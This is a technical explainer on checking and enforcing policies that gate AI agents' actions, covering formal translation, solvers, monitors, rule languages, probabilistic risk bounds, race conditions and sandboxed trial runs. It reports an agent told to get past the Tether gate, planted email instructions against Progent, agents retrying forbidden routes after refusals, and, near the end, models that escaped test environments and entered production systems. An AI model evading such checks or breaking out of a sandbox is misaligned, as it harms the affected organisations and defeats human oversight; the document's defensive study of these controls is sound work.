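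A computer can often prove that two formal policies agree, but it can't prove that a formal policy agrees with an ordinary sentence, because the sentence doesn't determine a decision in every state. The shop's instruction, for example, doesn't settle the $40 case. Someone has to decide what the instruction means, and writing that decision down exactly produces another formal policy. A computer could then prove that the two policies match, but someone would still have to judge whether either one matches the instruction.

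The paper therefore predicts that any automatic comparison of text and policy will be probabilistic, and identifies three open problems. One is to tie words such as "sensitive" to particular data in the system. Another is to find restricted forms of text and policy that make the comparison reliable. The last is to limit how far an automatically written policy can depart from its text, including when the agent's task changes.

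Tests can still reveal many disagreements between the condition and what was meant. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the rules, because they take few resources to run and a person has to interpret something only when a test finds a fault.

### Conflicts, gaps and rules that never apply

Suppose the shop adds the rule "never refund clearance items". If a manager then approves a refund for a clearance item, the two rules conflict. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, can find such a request before any customer makes it.

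Many policy languages settle conflicts automatically. In Cedar, an access-control language from Amazon, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so the gate would refuse the refund. This rule is predictable, but the shop may have wanted to let managers make exceptions. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate written requirements into Cedar and sends such conflicts back for review. If the conditions for an action contradict each other, it removes them one at a time until it has the smallest set that still conflicts, so the reviewer has less to read.

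The next test is for situations that no rule covers. For each kind of action, AutoCedar asks the reviewer whether the requirements list every case in which it is allowed. If they do, the final policy must block the action in all other cases. If not, the policy may allow or block it in the unlisted cases. AutoCedar doesn't check actions that the requirements never mention. Cedar blocks these by default, but if the model adds a rule that allows one, no check will reject it. A developer should therefore also look through the agent's tools for any that the requirements omit.

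Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, warn that a wrong assumption about the system's data can produce a rule that never matches and never raises an error. For example, a rule that blocks refunds for items marked "clearance" does nothing if the database marks them "CLR". A solver may miss this mistake because the rule's condition could logically be met. Running the rule on real records and counting the matches is more likely to reveal it.

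Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's statements with a company's policy, also look for variables that no rule uses. An unused variable may mean the translator defined a concept, such as a customer's age, but left out the rule that needed it.

### Asking the policy's owner

Once a developer has two candidate conditions, *A* and *B*, a solver can search for a request that satisfies exactly one of them:

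(*A* ∧ ¬*B*) ∨ (¬*A* ∧ *B*)

For the refund conditions, assume that a refund is never larger than its order. Every solution then has an order total of at least $100, a refund below $100 and no approval. The developer can ask the shop's owner whether the agent should refund $40 on a $150 order without approval, and the owner can answer without reading a formula. If the solver proves that no request separates the two conditions, they are equivalent and the developer doesn't need to ask the owner to choose between them.

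Amazon's service produces this kind of question. When its language models translate a statement differently, it shows the user two of the translations and a case that is possible under one but not the other, as An, Bayless and colleagues explain in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. But if every model makes the same mistake, the service has no differing translations to compare and produces no question.

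Another way to find misunderstandings is to translate the rule back into ordinary language. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a model describes each formal rule without seeing the original text, and the system then compares that description with the text. Withholding the text makes the model less likely to read the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

The description can still be wrong. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that language models explain access policies fluently but reason about their meaning imprecisely. The paper's tool calculates which requests a policy allows, has a model simplify the result, and rejects the simplification if it is not accurate enough. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

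### Replaying past decisions

A developer can also run the new policy on recorded requests and compare its decisions with the right ones. Palumbo and colleagues' experiment shows how this can fail. A language model translated an airline's customer service policy five times. The researchers revised each translation until it agreed with a language-model judge on every decision recorded in ten practice tasks. They then used the revised translation to control an agent on three new tasks.

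The agent succeeded in 67% to 100% of its 15 runs with each policy. With five translations from an earlier version of the method, the lowest success rate was 53%. The agent's success rate was 100% with a policy the researchers wrote by hand.

Seven of the eight failures in the main experiment were wrongly blocked cancellations in the same task. The airline's policy offers several ways to qualify for a cancellation, and the customer's reason matters only when the claim is based on travel insurance. The main error was to require an accepted reason for every cancellation. The practice recordings contained only three attempted cancellations, and the judge considered all three violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have agreed with the judge each time.

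A replay set therefore needs requests that each rule should allow as well as ones it should block, and the correct decisions need to come from an independent source. Here the same model translated the policy and judged the decisions, so a misreading of the policy could affect both. Decisions by the shop's own staff would be more independent, although staff make mistakes too. If all their past refunds were for whole orders, even perfect records couldn't show which refund condition is right.

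### Altering the rules on purpose

Even if a policy passes every test, the tests may be too weak. Mutation testing checks for this by making a small deliberate error in the rules and running the tests again. If the tests still pass, they would also miss the same error made by accident.

Suppose the shop's owner confirms that the limit applies to the amount refunded. Each of these alterations needs a particular request to expose it:

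| Alteration | Request that exposes it |
|---|---|
| "Less than $100" becomes "$100 or less" | $100 refund without approval |
| The limit applies to the order total | $40 refund on a $150 order without approval |
| Approval no longer counts | $120 refund with approval |
| Every refund needs approval as well as being under $100 | $80 refund without approval |
| Any employee can approve | $120 refund approved by a shop assistant |

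A test set made up of the $80 refund and the two $120 refunds from the first table would catch only the third and fourth alterations. The developer should add the missing requests and ask the owner for the right answers.

Vatsa and colleagues deleted the rule against downloading tracks under embargo from a policy for a music-sharing app. The solver then found a request that the altered policy wrongly allowed, in which a producer downloads an embargoed track. This shows that the check can catch a missing rule, but they tried only this one alteration, so the result doesn't show what share of mistakes the check would catch.

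### How accurately language models translate policies

Reported accuracy can mean that a policy matches its formal specification or that it matches what people wanted. AutoCedar's results show the difference. The system first builds the specification from small conditions, each approved by a person or a language model. A separate model call then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against the specification.

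When Vatsa and colleagues supplied the target, AutoCedar produced a policy that met it in all 221 tasks. In a separate test of 200 cases, AutoCedar had to work out the target from a written requirement, and the researchers compared its policy with a reference policy it had not seen. It completed 197 policies, all of which met the targets it had worked out, but only 178 (89% of the 200) allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. In the other 19, the target was wrong. The same model without a target or a solver matched the reference in 66% of cases.

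In 17 of the 19 faulty cases, the target required the policy to allow something the reference prohibited. A gate using those policies would have released forbidden actions, and a formal check would have confirmed that releasing them was correct.

The 89% would probably be lower in practice. A language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most company documents. On requirements for three real kinds of system, including medical records and course registration, AutoCedar decided 268 of 316 test requests correctly. It could not express 46 of the others because its vocabulary lacked the necessary concepts, and it got two wrong. Direct translation by the same model got 109 right.

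Errors in the vocabulary are especially hard to detect. If the system records only that someone is a "band member", a rule for sharing an album with its band will also let in members of every other band. In Vatsa and colleagues' example run, the model correctly linked each album to its band. But it translated the producer's permission into a check only that the user is marked as a producer, so the producer of any album can download the tracks. The policy still passed all seven formal checks. The paper later uses this permission to show how a reviewer could correct a rule.

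#### High soundness with few approvals

An and colleagues report that Amazon's service reached 99.4% soundness in its strictest setting, which requires three language models to agree on the translation of a statement. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%.

The service approved 169 of the 1,131 valid statements in the test, or 14.9%. It also approved 10 invalid ones, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. With a single translation, it approved 28% of the valid statements but also 27 invalid ones. The service checks statements rather than actions, but a gate with this record would block most acceptable actions.

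An and colleagues' example shows that a solver's answer can depend on how someone reads a phrase. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says that this isn't enough. The service finds a way to pay about $35.34 in total by buying discounted credits. This assumes that the 10% tax on the "final expense" applies to what the visitor spends after using credits. If it applied to the full admission fee, the cheapest visit would cost $35.75 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can calculate the total under either reading, but the park has to specify which one it meant.

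#### High block rates

A policy that blocks many actions may still be a poor translation of the written rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. They added constraints from an existing program, then replayed recorded runs. In ordinary tasks, where no one tried to manipulate the agent, the policy blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

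Many of these blocks may have been correct, since the rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before making a change. But a single rule against all changes would have blocked all 259 runs, and Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered, not whether an agent could still do its job.

### Proving properties of whole sequences

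If the shop limits the amount of each refund, an agent can make three $40 refunds on the same $150 order, $120 in total, without approval, because each one satisfies the condition. Preventing this requires a rule about sequences of actions. There are too many sequences to test them all, but a proof can cover every one.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves such properties for a policy that controls coding agents. The policy has 24 rules about actions such as reading, copying and uploading files. Each file has a confidentiality label (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and a label for whether its contents are trusted. The agent's context also has labels, which reflect what the agent has read.

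Copying a file passes on its label. An agent is allowed to upload a public report, but if it copies a sensitive list of servers into the report, the report becomes Sensitive and the same upload command fails. The upload also fails if the agent passes the list through several temporary files first.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants, statements that remain true however many allowed actions the agent takes:

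- Secret data never enters the agent's context.
- An agent that has seen sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain higher privileges.
- Such an agent can't change protected files, apart from caches.
- No agent can change protected system files, apart from listed exemptions.
- Secret data stays on local machines, and sensitive data can also go only to the application's own services.
- No data goes to a blocked host.
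- If the operator lists permitted hosts, the agent can't contact any other outside host.

The proofs use induction on the length of the sequence. For the first invariant, let *T* be the confidentiality label of the agent's context, which starts no higher than Sensitive. Only reading data or receiving it from the network can raise *T*, and the new value is the higher of *T* and the data's label. The policy allows these actions only if the data's label is Sensitive or lower. So if *T* is at most Sensitive before an action, it is at most Sensitive afterwards, and it never reaches Secret. The full proof must also show that labels stay correct as data moves, so that a secret file can't lose its label when the agent copies it.

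A language model writes the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false theorem. If the policy doesn't guarantee an invariant, the model can instead look for a sequence of allowed actions that breaks it.

#### What the proofs assume

The theorem holds whatever labels the files start with, so it doesn't show that those labels are right. The paper's default labels classify `/etc/shadow`, the Linux file that stores scrambled passwords, as Internal. The policy lets Internal data go to any host that isn't blocked, unless the operator has listed the permitted hosts. With the default settings, an agent could therefore upload this file without breaking any of the seven invariants. An operator who considers the file secret has to change its label.

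The proofs also assume that Tether correctly identifies what the agent did. Tether infers actions such as "copy" from the low-level requests a command makes to the operating system. If it misses a copy, the new file may get too low a label, and the proof will apply to a different sequence of actions from the one that occurred.

To test this step, Sistla and colleagues generated random sequences of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They turned each sequence into a working script, ran it, and compared Tether's labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also instructed an agent to try to get past the system. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of the system as the researchers fixed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. A proof about the policy could not have revealed such gaps. The attacks covered only ten tasks, so others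 may remain.

The invariants also don't guarantee that the agent can do useful work, since a policy that blocks everything satisfies all seven. Sistla and colleagues therefore alternated between replaying recorded runs to find false blocks and proving that the revised policy still satisfied the invariants. The invariants are an interpretation of what people want and could also be wrong, but an owner can check seven short statements more easily than 24 interacting rules.

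Tether follows labels, not sums of money, so it can't yet prove that the total refunded for an order stays within a limit. The researchers suggest extending it to track counts and rate limits, and a running total for each order would be a similar addition. The shop would still have to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or to their total.

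## Enforcing the condition when the action is requested

A condition protects nothing unless a gate tests it on every relevant action. Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor, a term from a 1972 report that James Anderson wrote for the US Air Force. It has three requirements:

- Every action passes through it.
- The agent cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for someone to verify.

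Operators usually meet the first requirement by giving the credentials only to the gate, so that a payment can happen only if the gate sends it. At PocketOS, the agent could read a file that contained a working token. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that complete coverage depends on how an operator installs the gate, so a proof about the gate's logic doesn't show that coverage is complete. To meet the second requirement, the gate should run under a separate account, which also holds its rules, and the agent should not be able to change that account's files.

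Gates that use a language model to judge each action have trouble meeting the third requirement, because nobody can verify a language model the way they can verify a short program. A common compromise is to let a model write rules or supply evidence while ordinary code makes the decision.

### One cycle of the gate

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe what a gate does with each call. Let *s* be the state that the gate keeps track of and *t* the proposed call:

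1. The gate intercepts *t* before it runs.
2. It projects the next state, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a rule for how each kind of call changes the state.
3. It evaluates whether *s*′ satisfies the policy.
4. If so, it releases the call and *s*′ becomes the current state. If not, it discards *s*′, keeps *s* and gives the agent a reason.

Suppose an accounts agent may spend $1,000 a month and has spent $800. If it proposes a $150 payment, the gate projects a total of $950 and releases the payment. If the agent then proposes another $100, the projected total is $1,050, so the gate blocks the payment and reports that it would exceed the limit by $50.

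The state is only the gate's own record. If the bank rejects the first payment and nobody corrects the record, the gate will wrongly block later payments. The projection is also simple, since it only adds two numbers. Predicting a call's effect on a whole system is much harder.

The agent needs the reason for a refusal to decide what to do next. If it learns only that a payment was refused, it may try the same payment again, but if it learns that the payment was $50 over the limit, it can propose a smaller one or ask for a higher limit.

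### What a gate can enforce

A gate that can only watch an agent and halt it has information only about the steps so far. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) points out that this isn't enough to predict future steps or determine what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The paper shows that such a gate can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite step and can't be corrected by any later step. Formally, if *P* is the set of acceptable runs, every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.

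"Never pay an invoice twice" is a safety property. The second payment would violate it, so the gate can stop the agent just before that payment.

A gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually receipted." If the agent has paid and sent no receipt, it may still send one later, so the gate can never detect a violation. Halting the agent would make things worse by preventing it from sending the receipt.

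Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back or insert its own. For the receipt rule, the gate could hold the payment until the agent has prepared the receipt, then release both. This works only if the payment can wait and the receipt doesn't need anything from the bank, such as a reference number. Otherwise the gate could insert its own email with the receipt after the payment, though that email might fail to send.

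Another option is to add a deadline. "Every payment is receipted within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a violation now happens at a definite moment. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The gate can observe but not prevent the passing of time or anything the vendor does, so it has to act before the deadline, for example by sending the receipt itself after 23 hours.

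Secrecy is even harder to enforce, because it isn't a property of a single run. Suppose two vendors bid for a contract and the agent tells one of them, "We can't accept your offer." If the agent would have sent this message whatever the rival had bid, the vendor learns nothing about the rival's bid. If it would have sent the message only when the rival's bid was lower, the vendor learns something confidential. The recorded run can be identical in both cases, because they differ in what the agent would have done in another run, which the gate never observes.

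Gates therefore enforce a stricter rule that applies to each run separately, such as "after reading a confidential bid, the agent sends nothing to other bidders". Tether's confidentiality labels work this way. The stricter rule causes false blocks, because the gate also stops messages that would have revealed nothing.

### Checking a whole plan or one step at a time

Like the receipt rule, completing the user's task requires something to happen eventually, and a gate that can only halt the agent can't make it happen. This helps explain a result that the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls the most consequential in its field.

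In that study, two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, handled simulated customer service tasks behind a gate that blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. Yet in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they tended to try another forbidden route to the same goal instead of finding a permitted one, and got stuck in a loop of refusals. The survey calls this the verifier tax.

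Nobody has replicated these figures. The survey gives them its lowest rating for certainty, since they come from one study in one domain, and larger models may respond better to a refusal. Part of the shortfall may also come from tasks that such small models would have failed even without a gate. Even so, a high block rate doesn't mean that tasks get completed.

A whole-plan check can avoid the loop by rejecting a bad plan before the agent starts. The survey describes AgentProof, which checks workflow graphs. These diagrams define which agent or tool may run after another. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes, and its result applies to every run that follows the graph. However, an agent that decides its steps as it goes has no such graph to check.

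| | Whole plan | Each step |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A complete plan in advance | Only the next action and the state so far |
| When it finds a problem | Before anything has happened | Possibly after earlier steps have taken effect |
| What it can miss | Changes in the world after the check | Harm that depends on later steps |
| Studies in the survey (of 38) | 15 | 8 |

The table leaves out studies that review the record afterwards or have no definite moment of checking.

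A gate can also steer the agent instead of only refusing. Agent-C, another system in the survey, checks a tool call while the model is still writing it and makes the model produce one that follows the rules. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results are encouraging, although the survey rates the certainty of the 100% figure as very low too. The method also needs access to the model's word-by-word output, which a company that rents a model may not have.

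Some systems combine the two kinds of check. VeriGuard proves properties of a policy before deployment and then uses the policy to filter each action. For an accounts agent, the company could check in advance that the approval step always comes before payment, then check the amount and vendor on each call.

### Preconditions and rule languages

A precondition is a condition that must be true just before a particular kind of action. Developers could write preconditions into each tool, but a separate rule language keeps them in one place where an auditor can read them. AgentSpec and Progent are two such languages, with opposite defaults.

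Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from three parts. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, who is the user's son, though a new colleague might also be called Bob:

- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Enforce: ask the user to confirm.

Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a fixed action or make the model reconsider. If no rule applies, the action goes ahead.

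*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks an action unless a rule allows it. Each rule allows or forbids a tool depending on its arguments. For example, an accounts agent might have the rule "allow payments when the amount is at most 500 and the vendor is on the approved list". The gate tests the rules that forbid a call first, then those that allow it. If none matches, it blocks the call and returns the reason.

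Progent's default is safer for an agent that handles money, but somebody has to list everything the agent may do for each task.

Progent uses a language model to write that list from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. This is risky, because the agent may have read an email containing planted instructions. Shi and colleagues therefore have a solver compare each new policy *P*′ with the old policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

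*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The model can remove permissions freely but needs approval to add any. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model requests permission to read messages and post to Slack. These are additions, so they need approval. When the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name, which needs no approval. If a Slack message contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model is fooled into requesting permission to send email, the solver detects another addition and the approver can refuse it.

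#### Safety, task success and delay

The main results for both systems are:

| Test | Measure | Without the gate | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Dangerous tasks carried out | 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% |
| AgentSpec, household robot | Safe tasks completed | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | Attacks that succeeded | 70.3% | 3.9% |

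Task success stayed about the same with Progent. AgentSpec scored perfectly on dangerous tasks, but its rules were written for the kinds of hazard in the test, so the score is less impressive than it looks. One rule, which covered 96 of the dangerous tasks, stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything outside a list of objects that can safely get wet, such as houseplants. The rule's accuracy depends on that list.

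Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs programs, and report that it detected over 90% of the risky ones. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The rate rises to 91% if 58 unflagged programs are excluded because they belonged to two categories in which the agent had not produced the fault the test asked for. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only three of 25 programs. When the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs, they judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

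AgentSpec's checks added little delay, taking an average of 2.83 milliseconds to evaluate for programs and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted about ten seconds. Waiting for a person to confirm an action takes far longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* compared the delay of six monitoring systems and gave a figure in milliseconds only for AgentSpec. Progent also decides by simply comparing rules and arguments, but its language model has to write and revise the policy, and calls to that model probably account for most of its delay.

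Progent's main tests automatically approved every request for new permissions, to imitate a careless user. The fall in the attack success rate to 1.0% therefore came from the quality of the model's policies, not from the guarantee about added permissions. With updates switched off, the first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates added permissions, so such reviews need not take much time.

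These figures come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer agents resist planted instructions better on their own, so a gate has fewer attacks left to block. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also exclude harm that an agent can do within its permissions. If the task is to buy a printer, the agent may choose the wrong one because of a misleading product page, and the purchase will still satisfy every rule.

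### Actions that succeed in the wrong place

The gates above control whether the agent may take an action. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi asks whether the action, as written, will do what it is supposed to do. Each trial either succeeds, fails cleanly (the gate blocks the action or the action has no effect), or fails silently (the action takes effect in the wrong place without an error).

Because a gate could avoid silent failures by refusing everything, Althoubi measures two things: the share of admitted actions that fail silently, and applicability, the share of all actions that the gate admits and that turn out right. For edits to a file that had changed since the agent read it, the results depended on how the edit identified its target:

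| How the edit finds its place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring spaces | 57.1% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Choosing the closest match may be best for single edits if someone tests the code afterwards. But when an edit changed several places at once, each quotation was shorter and the share of silent failures rose to 39.3%. Even exact quotation is safe only if the program refuses ambiguous cases. When the program took the first match instead, 2.0% of the edits landed in the wrong place.

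Althoubi's gate for edits, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if the quotation is at least two lines long, the match is at least 90% similar, and it beats the next-best match by at least 20 percentage points. It allowed one silent failure in 8,320 trials, but it could apply only 51% of edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the closest match. If it admitted about half of all the trials, its failure rate was roughly one in 4,000 admitted edits.

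The gate for shell commands shows a similar trade-off. Two of its checks, for valid grammar and for whether the program exists, never rejected a valid command in the test but caught only half of the invalid ones. The other detections, and all 198 false blocks, came from checking each option against the program's help text, which is often incomplete. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the first two checks, and warning about doubtful options instead of blocking them. The whole check typically takes 2.55 milliseconds.

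Skipping one ambiguous type of option reduced false blocks from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands, with no loss of detection on the benchmark. However, none of the benchmark's errors were of the type that the gate now skips, and in real use some would be.

All the errors were artificial. Althoubi tried only 42 commands and nine edits written by a real model, and all were valid, so the study doesn't measure how often agents make such mistakes. It does show that the format of an action can matter more than the check. An operator can avoid most silent edits by choosing tools that quote the code they replace.

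### When the condition is only probably true

Software can often only estimate the probability that a file contains personal data or that a button on the screen is the right one. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agents that click and type in desktop programs. Before each step that changes something, the gate uses a model that can read the screen to judge whether the step should run now, and blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold θ. Lowering θ prevents more wrong steps but also blocks more correct ones.

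Applying a threshold to each judgement separately can fail when a policy depends on several judgements. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent wants to send text based on two messages to an outside service, and the policy forbids this if either message is about a confidential matter. A classifier estimates the probability of this as 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the other. With a threshold of 0.5, neither counts as confidential and the gate allows the request. But if the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it could be as high as 70%.

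Independence is as dangerous an assumption for software as it is for two people who approve the same payment. A redaction tool that doesn't recognise a name the first time will probably miss it again. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest risk that is possible under any relationship between the judgements. For two events, the limits are

*P*(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(*P*(*A*), *P*(*B*))

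*P*(*A* or *B*) ≤ min(1, *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*))

Their main example has two files. File *a* is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file *b* with probability 0.2. The agent runs *a* through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with *b* and prepares to send it to a vendor:

| | Assuming independence | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.10 |
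| The merged file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.300 |

If the company blocks any action with a risk of 30% or more, it will block the email under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the other one.

Finding the exact worst case for a long run means considering every combination of facts, and *n* yes-or-no facts have 2ⁿ combinations. The researchers use a faster approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs. They prove that it is "sound", meaning that it never underestimates the worst-case risk, though it may cause extra false blocks.

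#### What the bound assumes

The proof holds however the uncertain labels are related, but it assumes that the range given for each label is right. An engineer gets this range by testing the tool on examples with known answers. For instance, if a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 100 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3%. This limit applies only to files like those in the test. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tool fail more often, and that the rules for how each command passes on sensitive data are correct. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the real risk can exceed the bound.

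On 197 recorded runs of shell commands, the method made the same decisions as the exact calculation when the limit was 20%. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of the runs that should have been blocked, and a gate with a separate threshold for each label caught 72%. The average check took 221 milliseconds, which is far longer than AgentSpec's but short for an agent that may spend several seconds on each step.

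These results measure how closely the method agrees with a calculation, not how many leaks it prevents. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random and left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact answer would have taken too long to compute. The method is also weakest on longer runs. If an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. After enough merging, the gate would block everything. Information about how the labels are related can lower the bound, but someone has to supply that information, and it has to be correct.

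### The race between check and effect

All these gates can make a correct decision that is out of date by the time the action runs. Take the agent with a $1,000 limit that has spent $800, and suppose it requests two payments of $150 at the same moment:

| Step | Payment A | Payment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads a total of $800 | |
| 2 | | The gate reads a total of $800 |
| 3 | $950 is within the limit, so it passes | |
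| 4 | | $950 is within the limit, so it passes |
| 5 | The bank pays $150 | |
| 6 | | The bank pays $150 |

Each payment is acceptable alone, but together they bring the total to $1,100. If each request writes back the total it calculated, the record will also be wrong, showing $950, and the gate will allow another $50. Testing the condition on one payment at a time would not reveal this fault.

The most direct remedy is to make the check and the write atomic, so that nothing else can change the total between them. In a database, one command can do both:

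`UPDATE budget SET spent = spent + 150 WHERE spent + 150 <= 1000`

Payment A raises the total to $950. When payment B's command runs, the condition fails because the new total would be $1,100, which is over the limit. The command changes nothing, and the gate rejects the payment. Commands for payments from the same budget have to run one at a time, but each blocks the others only while it runs.

An atomic command doesn't suit a check that takes several seconds, such as asking a model whether an invoice looks genuine, because other payments would have to wait. Version comparison avoids the wait. The gate reads the total and its version number, say 7, and does its checks. It writes the new total only if the version is still 7, and the write changes the version to 8. If another payment has already made that change, the gate finds version 8 when it tries to write the total for payment B, so it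 reads the total again and repeats the check. This is efficient when payments rarely clash, but under heavy traffic some requests may have to start over many times.

The version must be attached to the data the condition depends on. If the system stores each payment as a separate row and adds up the rows when needed, payments A and B create different rows, and neither changes the other's version. The gate then needs either one shared record for the budget or a database setting that makes transactions behave as if they ran one after another.

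The third remedy is to check again at commit, which catches a vendor that the company has blocklisted since approving the payment. The repeated check must be atomic with the write, or the same race can happen in the shorter interval between them.

If an outside bank moves the money, the database can't include the payment in its own transaction. The gate should add the $150 to the total as a reservation, then send the payment, and remove the reservation only if the bank definitely rejects it.

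Wu and colleagues, who all work for a security company, separate the decision to approve an action from the permission to carry it out. Each approved action receives a single-use grant that covers only that action, with its exact amount and recipient. The system checks current conditions again when the agent uses the grant. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. The test covered one type of transfer and stored the grants in one computer's memory, so it shows that the design can work but not how it would perform across many servers.

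Single-use grants stop the agent from using one approval twice, but they don't protect the budget by themselves. Payments A and B would each have a valid grant, so the gate still has to check the shared total and reserve the money when the agent uses each grant.

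## Predicting what an action will do

The condition "this command deletes at most 20 files" concerns a result, so a gate has to determine beforehand which files the command would delete, and the command's text alone isn't enough for that. The most accurate method is to run the action somewhere the gate can still discard the result. Dry runs are less accurate, and replies or forecasts written by a language model are the least accurate.

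### Trial runs inside a transaction

A gate can try out a database command inside an open transaction, as EffectMatch does. Suppose an accounts agent wants to cancel one vendor's late fees, and the condition allows at most 50 changed rows. If the agent leaves the vendor out of its command, the trial changes 4,100 rows and the gate rolls the changes back. The gate doesn't need to analyze the command, because the database has run it on the real data with the real triggers.

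The trial can still have side effects. Until it ends, nobody else can change the rows it has modified. A trigger that contacts an outside service will also do so during the trial. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, doesn't reuse automatically assigned numbers, so a cancelled trial can leave a gap in invoice numbers. In MySQL, another common database, deleting a table takes effect immediately even inside a transaction, and rolling back won't restore the table.

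### Trial runs on a copy

If an action also affects files and running programs, the gate can try it on a copy of the whole environment. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes branches that give each trial its own view of the files and its own group of processes. Copy-on-write keeps the overhead low. Creating a branch takes less than 350 microseconds, and committing a small set of changes takes less than a millisecond.

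A good copy of a system can show very accurately what an action will do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, saved and reset a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to see what each possible action would do. The results differed from the live states in fewer than 1% of cases, mostly because colours or advertisements on web pages had changed.

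Databases are harder to branch on a large scale. According to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025), agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often. Duplicating the whole database for each branch would be impractical. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) tested Neon and four other systems on a benchmark in which agents explore many alternatives, and none of the five completed it. Such searches can need hundreds or thousands of branches, but a gate needs only one for each risky action, so this result is less of a concern for safety checks.

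#### Blocking outgoing effects

A copy of a company's system usually includes its access tokens. If an agent tests a payment run on a copy that can still reach the bank, the test will send real payments to vendors. The operator therefore has to cut the copy's network connections, remove the real credentials and replace outside services with stand-ins.

This isolation can fail. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses two cases that came to light in July 2026. In one, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in the program that fetched its software packages, then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, a review of 141,006 test runs found three in which Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured environment. The models entered three organisations' production systems, which they treated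 as part of the exercise.

Stand-ins also make the trial less faithful. Krentsel and colleagues describe one that ignores the real service's request limit, so a batch of 1,000 payments might succeed on the copy but stop halfway in production. Production also changes after someone makes the copy. In another of their examples, a program passes its tests but later runs out of memory because a driver update has left less available.

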